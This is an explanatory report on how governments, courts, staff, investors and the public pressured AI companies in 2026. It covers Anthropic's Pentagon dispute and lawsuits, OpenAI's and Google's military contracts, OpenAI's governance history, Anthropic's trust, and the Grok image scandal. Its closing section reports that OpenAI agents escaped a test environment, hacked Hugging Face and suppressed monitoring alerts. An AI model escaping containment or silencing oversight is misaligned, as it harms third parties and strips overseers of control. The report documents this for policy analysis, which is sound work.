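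Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, had been trading draft wording by email since December. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

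President Trump acted more than an hour before the deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 3.47 p.m. | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products |
| About an hour later | Hegseth announces the supply-chain label and forbids military contractors to do any business with Anthropic |
| Later that day | OpenAI agrees a deal for classified networks |
| 2 March | OpenAI publishes extra wording on surveillance |
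| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of the label |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| March | xAI signs |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the government's measures |
| Late April | Google signs |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

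The date for xAI is approximate. It comes from Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, which dates OpenAI's deal a few days too late, in March.

Talks with Anthropic continued after the ban. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each company agreed to

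OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). What is known of Google's terms comes from leaks. Google has never confirmed them, and the central phrase came from one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Reports describe xAI's terms only as similar to the others.

| | Anthropic's offer | OpenAI, first version | OpenAI, amended | Google, as reported |
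|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Unchanged | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight |
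| Control over safety systems | None once the model is deployed | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Unchanged | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

The first version of OpenAI's contract mostly restated existing rules. Its weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Pentagon might be able to loosen the limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI says the Pentagon can't do this, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But in the passages OpenAI published, the only policy tied to a particular date is a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons.

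OpenAI relied more on technical controls. Its models would run only on cloud servers, behind filters that it maintained, and staff with security clearance would help oversee their use. OpenAI claimed that this gave better protection than Anthropic's original contract, and the claim has some merit. Anthropic had firmer promises from the Pentagon but no way to check or enforce them, because it could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The promises to OpenAI were looser, but the company had some ability to check that they were kept. Amodei reportedly told staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

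Google's terms look weaker in both respects. The experts who thought them unenforceable focused on the words "should not", which express an intention but don't forbid anything. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". OpenAI kept control of its filters, but Google agreed to change its own on request, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted. Google called its arrangement a responsible way to support national security.

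Google still drew less scrutiny, probably because of the timing and secrecy of its deal. OpenAI signed hours after the government punished its rival, which looked opportunistic, and then published wording that critics could criticize line by line. Google signed two months later, after others had accepted similar terms, and its full contract is classified. A company that discloses its terms may therefore face more pressure than one that keeps worse terms secret.

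Tom's Hardware reported that Google left a $100 million military drone-swarm programme, officially for lack of resources, but that internal records reviewed by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an ethics review. Concern about weapons may have changed Google's decision without any public concession.

### Did pressure change OpenAI's contract?

Altman announced the amendment on 2 March, three days after the deal. He wrote that OpenAI had been working with the Pentagon "to make some additions in our agreement to make our principles very clear", as quoted by The Intercept (2026). The new wording bars the military from "intentionally" using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services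 without a new agreement.

The clause on purchased data is a real improvement because it covers mass surveillance using data bought legally from brokers, which OpenAI's first version did not clearly rule out.

The amendment still leaves gaps. A programme aimed at foreigners might collect many Americans' messages without "intentionally" monitoring them. The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting any legal surveillance. The clause on weapons did not change.

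The case that pressure produced the amendment is strong on the five tests of cause. The timing fits. On 28 February OpenAI was still defending its first version as having more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, and gave no sign of planning a revision. Altman's apology for a "sloppy" deal was embarrassing enough to be credible. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached Michael about the change, so the Pentagon does not seem to have prompted it.

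The comparison with Google also suggests that public reaction affected the terms. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, but Google, which faced a much smaller public reaction, apparently accepted weaker ones. If the Pentagon had simply wanted clearer wording on surveillance, we might expect it in Google's contract too. Google's full contract is secret, so this evidence is tentative.

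OpenAI gave up relatively little in the amendment. It kept the contract, and it said the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI did give up immediate sales to the military's intelligence agencies, but it can still negotiate a separate deal with them.

It is harder to judge whether the new terms will last. On 3 March the two sides had not formally signed the new wording, and outsiders cannot observe how the military uses a model on a classified network. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would have to detect the breach and be willing to lose the customer. The people who protested cannot make it act. Brown himself thought that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

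Pressure very probably caused the amendment, but it was not a substantive concession. OpenAI changed the wording on a point that mattered and gave up little by doing so.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed it from a shared AI service, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. More than 100 corporate customers soon contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

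Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It put the possible damage to its 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the court suspended the measures in March. But the court did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the military had almost finished replacing Claude for classified work.

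Anthropic's consumer downloads jumped during the dispute, and the company had a record stock-market listing in November. The government's lawyers cited its rising valuation as evidence that the ban had not hurt it. The judge replied that suspending the ban had limited the harm.

The refusal counts against the sceptical view that labs abandon their principles whenever keeping them would cost money. Amodei risked billions of dollars and could hardly have relied on new subscribers to make up for it. But the refusal is weak evidence that public opinion constrains companies. The two limits were already in Anthropic's military terms, no boycott or petition had forced the company to adopt them, and the public rewarded the company only after it had made its decision.

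### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin considered a 2010 law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

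Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The third point is usually the hardest to prove, but in this case the evidence came from Michael's own memo justifying the label. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

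The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. During those two years, officials had praised Claude and given the company a high security clearance. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

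The case before the appeals court in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April the court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk because its built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not to punish the company for its views on regulation.

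The two rulings rest on different laws and give conflicting accounts of the same week. If Lin is right, Anthropic could have avoided the punishment by staying quiet. If the appeals judges are right, a supplier can lose its place in the defence market for a refusal alone. Any lab considering a promise to its staff about military work would then have to weigh that risk.

Outside support did not protect Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. The company's briefs came from groups that included former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and trade associations. They show that Anthropic had respectable allies across the political spectrum, but they do not measure public opinion, and judges are not supposed to decide a case by how many briefs each side has.

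In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request in October, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured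 the executive.

### Should a company limit what an elected government may do?

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military fights. Common Dreams quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Company limits could also cause practical problems. Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, which could be disastrous in the middle of an operation. If several suppliers set their own conditions, commanders might not know which tools they could use for what.

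Joel Thayer makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who wrote the only brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. He objects to a supplier selling the military something it depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

Amodei answered that Anthropic had never tried to control military operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it move to another one. But he thought a company could refuse to sell a product for a job the product can't do safely, and he said today's models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Legislators wrote the rules on buying personal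 data before a machine could combine billions of records, so a use being lawful doesn't show that elected representatives considered and approved it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both accept that Anthropic may walk away and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether selling with conditions amounts to a veto and how far the government may go against a company that insists on them. The court record supports Anthropic on the veto question, because a supplier that cannot see or stop what its customer does has no veto in practice. A lab that runs its own filters, as OpenAI does, comes closer to having one.

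The accountability argument remains strong in principle. Many people liked Anthropic's two limits, but the same power would let another company impose limits they would hate. The argument would be even stronger if Congress had decided these questions. Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI, which leaves officials and executives to settle the questions by contract.

### When public and government approval diverge

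For both Anthropic and OpenAI, pleasing the public meant risking the government's approval, but the government could put far more pressure on them. The people who pledged to cancel ChatGPT could have cost OpenAI at most about $170 million a year, while Anthropic feared that its dispute with the government would cost it billions. The government could also scare off private customers uninvolved in the dispute, which boycotts rarely do.

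Public pressure on OpenAI succeeded on a point the Pentagon was willing to concede. The Pentagon may have cared less about the exact terms than about who appeared to be setting them. It agreed to OpenAI's extra limits over a weekend, and it was still close to a deal with Anthropic days after banning the company. A company that wants the government's approval may therefore be able to negotiate privately for limits its critics want, even when it could not demand them in public.

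Parts of the government also differed in how they treated Anthropic. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its ban in court, news reports said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model. That month, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

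## Boards, investors and OpenAI's nonprofit mission

Amodei risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms. In most companies, shareholders could replace a chief executive who did that. OpenAI and Anthropic instead gave power over their boards to a nonprofit and a trust, respectively, each with a public mission. Critics often cite these missions against the companies, but few critics could get a court to enforce them.

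### Who can enforce a mission

The law treats a charity's assets as dedicated to its purpose, so its directors may not hand them to private owners. State attorneys general enforce this on the public's behalf. Members of the public usually can't sue, and donors can sue only in limited circumstances. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Delaware's attorney general had authority over the nonprofit because it is incorporated there, and California's did because it operates there.

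The duty of a public benefit corporation is weaker, because the law gives its directors wide discretion over how to balance the public purpose against profit. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this legal form does not make directors accountable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over this balance only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the offer price as $83, so stockholders would have needed about 24,000 shares to sue.

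From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit arm, whose investors accepted a cap on their returns. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their duty to the mission, and investors could not vote them out.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

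Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.

On the Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

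Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a law firm's review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, and that the details remain in dispute. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after that review.

The board had the legal power to keep Altman out, but it gave way because it would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no employees. Staff could withhold nearly all of OpenAI's labour, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving because they could have kept the same boss and colleagues. In the model of concessions, L was close to the value of the whole company, and p was far higher than any later petition at Google or OpenAI could make it. Microsoft could not have dismissed the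 directors, and 700 people would have found it much harder to leave together without a single employer ready to hire them. Staff approval therefore probably decided the outcome, but only because Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable.

The signers also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because the board would not explain itself. How many signed for each reason can't be determined from the number of signatures.

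In 2023 OpenAI's staff protected the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board, the one body with a legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit. People who worry about AI companies often hope that staff will instead restrain management. The directors had formal authority, but most of the people they governed did not accept their decision as proper. A fuller explanation might have won some of them over. But apart from Sutskever, the directors who dismissed Altman did not work at OpenAI, and they would still have struggled to match the loyalty a chief executive can build by working with staff every day.

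### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work, but it would no longer control the company. OpenAI said it needed more capital than its existing structure could attract. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with the right to cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

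Former employees, Californian charities and Elon Musk objected to OpenAI's restructuring plan. The best-known protest was an open letter of April 2025, "Not For Private Gain", whose signers included former OpenAI staff, Nobel laureates and law professors. They argued that no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to steer the technology, which it could not do by making grants. They addressed the letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could go to court to block the plan.

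On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company went ahead with the other main change, replacing capped returns with ordinary shares.

The two attorneys general conditionally allowed the restructuring to proceed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake, and a memorandum with California confirmed the Foundation's power over the company's board. The memorandum also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders.

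Many of the Foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Halting a release could reduce the value of the Foundation's shares in the company, which make up most of its wealth. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

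### Critics or attorneys general?

It is unclear from the timing or OpenAI's stated reasons whether public criticism or the attorneys general's power caused the reversal. The open letter appeared about two weeks before the reversal, but both attorneys general had been reviewing the plan for months. OpenAI credited conversations with civic leaders and with the two offices.

OpenAI, unlike its rivals xAI and Anthropic, had to satisfy officials responsible for charities, and it was the only one of the three to back down. Musk's xAI dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 without needing an attorney general's consent, because no charity controlled it. Anthropic's founders took a majority of the general shareholder vote in 2026, also without having to satisfy such an official.

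The concession was significant because OpenAI gave up its plan to free the business from nonprofit control, and that control may still deter some investors. But OpenAI did end the cap on returns, probably the change investors wanted most, and SoftBank remained an investor. The concession has lasted more than a year, and because it is in a signed agreement with a state, OpenAI can't withdraw it as easily as it withdrew GPT-4o.

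The attorneys general probably decided the outcome. Public criticism gave these two elected officials arguments and made it politically harder to approve the first plan. If they had not had the power to go to court, the same letter would have had no more force than the petitions at Google.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He had helped start the company and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a money-making business without his knowledge.

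A win for Musk could have undone the October 2025 settlement. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in California found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding. Fortune (2026) reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

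The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The attorneys general are so far the only outsiders who have made OpenAI change its structure to protect the mission. California, one of their states, sued the company over a separate matter in November.

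### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic has never been controlled by a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit against its public purpose. The trustees choose their own successors. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so its main power is choosing directors.

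| Board seats | Who fills them | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, of which the co-founders hold 50.1% | The co-founders' special vote ends if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days |
| Three | The trust | None by the board or staff |
| One | The trust | A board committee can object and let staff decide |

The last row comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article that relays TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust appoints one designated director, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the question to an employee vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Most listed companies must fill their nominating committees with independent directors, but KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption for companies controlled by a single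 holder.

The designated seat could decide a close vote, because the trust and the founders otherwise have three seats each. If the two sides disagreed about releasing a dangerous model, employees might choose the director with the deciding vote. At OpenAI in 2023, staff backed the executives. Anthropic's staff may be more sympathetic to a trust that many of them knew about when they joined, but the company's executives are also its founders, and employees own shares.

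The trust has not always used its power. As of early October 2026, it had left one of its four board seats empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force Dario Amodei could break a tie.

Stockholders may also be able to override the trustees. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The threshold was to rise over time. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presented these provisions as a safeguard for stockholders. After finding no such override in the company's September 2026 charter, loops inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

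After the listing, the founders' power over the trust will depend heavily on how that supermajority is measured. If it is measured in votes, their 50.1% would let them block any attempt to abolish the trust and give them much of the supermajority needed to abolish it themselves. That would fit Mowshowitz's reading that founders and employees can overrule the trust together. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

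The listing does not seem to have weakened the trust's power over the board. Selling more shares can't dilute its right to elect four directors, and that right doesn't expire. Investors lost more, because the founders' vote now also controls the one seat that holders of preferred shares filled before the listing. Lichtenberg reports that if the founders disagree, their votes follow those of the public shareholders, so outside investors would have the most influence when the founders are split.

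Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires management to ask the board before releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If executives don't have to ask, the trust's majority could learn of a release too late to stop it.

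### What investors reward

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because of the company's duty to the public. Even if they did, the company still raised a record sum. Zinner puts the total at nearly $120 billion, counting the extra shares its banks could buy and a private sale to seven technology companies. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, 7% above the offer price. Nobody can observe what investors would have paid for the same company without the trust.

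Investors have often done well from companies that gave them little say. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping it. But the pattern helps explain why investors accept little voting power when they expect fast growth.

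OpenAI has had more difficulty. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, saying it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In August its finance chief told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), by 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027 and trying to raise no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

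The nonprofit's control may have put some investors off, but OpenAI's growing losses and Anthropic's lead in revenue by August are simpler explanations. If investors do come to blame the nonprofit's control, they could put pressure on the 2025 settlement. A critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement to get a better price. The attorneys general could refuse, but OpenAI could argue, as it could not in 2025, that the Foundation's own wealth depends on a successful listing.

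Suppliers may have more influence over Anthropic than its shareholders do. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, in non-voting stock. Existing contracts, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, require Anthropic to pay about $70.7 billion in the year starting in October 2026. Those contracts give suppliers rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

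### Which harms companies tell shareholders about

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can face legal liability for misleading statements, so their filings carry more weight than a voluntary safety report. If harm to the public always led to lawsuits, fines or lost sales for a company, its filings should mention that harm.

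Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this by comparing what companies disclosed with what went wrong. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which an AI system caused harm, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used such systems. AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and agreed closely with a human who checked samples. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so afterwards.

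Half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after.

| Kind of harm | Share of incidents whose type the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 67% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, employment and unsafe use | 36% to 45%, depending on the type |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power | 2% |

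In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent, Alphabet, had already warned of that kind of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not warn of that kind of harm in its filings before or after. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for only two of 40 incidents involving the concentration of power.

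Large companies might list more technical risks than social ones regardless of which incidents they have. To test this explanation, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 1,000 times. By chance, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, but they had warned of 1%. The gap also appeared within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

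The researchers argue that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, whereas damage to public debate rarely gives any individual a claim. The study did not measure costs, so some companies may have concealed risks that were financially important. Disclosure has improved for many harms. Companies failed to disclose the type of 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, however, the share since 2024 is still 96%.

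The study counts a vague warning about the right type of risk as disclosure, which favors the companies. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the specific product or harm. The filings alone also seem to do little to change conduct. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the other reforms the study describes also followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

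The study did not cover private companies, including OpenAI, even though the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic now has to file regular reports. In its first prospectus, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a broader harm to society than most companies mention.

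## Regulators, legislators, courts and local councils

Distrust of AI companies does not bind them until an official with legal authority acts on it. An incident or grievance must first draw officials' attention, which may lead to a threat, such as an investigation or a draft law. The company may then change something in the hope that officials will stop there. If they continue, the company may face an enforceable duty, which a court, regulator or contract partner can compel it to meet. In the model of concessions, an official threat raises the harm a company expects from doing nothing, and a law that also binds its rivals lowers the cost of real change.

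A campaign can fail at any of these stages. In 2026 a scandal over sexualised images led to a new law in less than a year, while demands to restrict frontier development itself led only to lawsuits and a bill.

### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X began letting users edit pictures with the Grok chatbot. Within days, people were using it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images. Grok posted many of them as public replies on X, so officials could see the problem without needing the power to inspect the company.

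| Date in 2026 | What officials did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to report on its response | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation | |
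| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X | |

The first change was a symbolic concession at best, because anyone who paid could still make the images. The British prime minister's office called it insulting to victims. The second change removed the feature for everyone. In the five days between them, two countries blocked the product and a third opened an investigation, so official threats very probably caused the second change. xAI also had less to lose than most companies in this position, because the leading rival chatbots already restricted such images and few customers would leave over losing the ability to undress strangers in pictures.

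Even then, Grok changed most where outsiders could see it. Reuters reporters tested it after the announcement and found that its public account had mostly stopped producing sexualised images, but that the private chatbot still produced them for 45 of 55 prompts. This looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although imperfect filters could also explain it. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within weeks, after the company gave assurances.

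Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban covers both selling and using such systems. A company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), so xAI can't simply blame its users.

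The link between the scandal and the law is unusually direct. Ministers negotiating the text referred to a "Grok amendment", and the Belgian digital minister, Vanessa Matz, used that name when she supported it. The case was easy to act on because the victims were identifiable people, the evidence was public, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the conduct.

But enforcement of the ban is a weak point, and EU law leaves it largely to national authorities. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Brussels Times reported that no date had been set for the parliamentary vote on Belgium's draft law.

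The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July and also benefited companies. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Public anger over one vivid harm quickly produced a narrow ban, but there was no comparable scandal to build support for the broader duties, which were delayed by a year or more.

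### Suing over escaped agents

Officials had fewer existing tools for dealing with harm that AI agents caused themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then began investigating. He now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

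Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims based on two legal ideas much older than AI. One is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. The other is deception, because Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were untrue. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

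OpenAI's concessions did not stop Bonta from suing. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found. Bonta used some of the company's disclosures against it, citing an OpenAI report from October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise.

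A rival lab's lawyers might conclude it is safer to publish less, as Google did with its Pentagon contract. This risk is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

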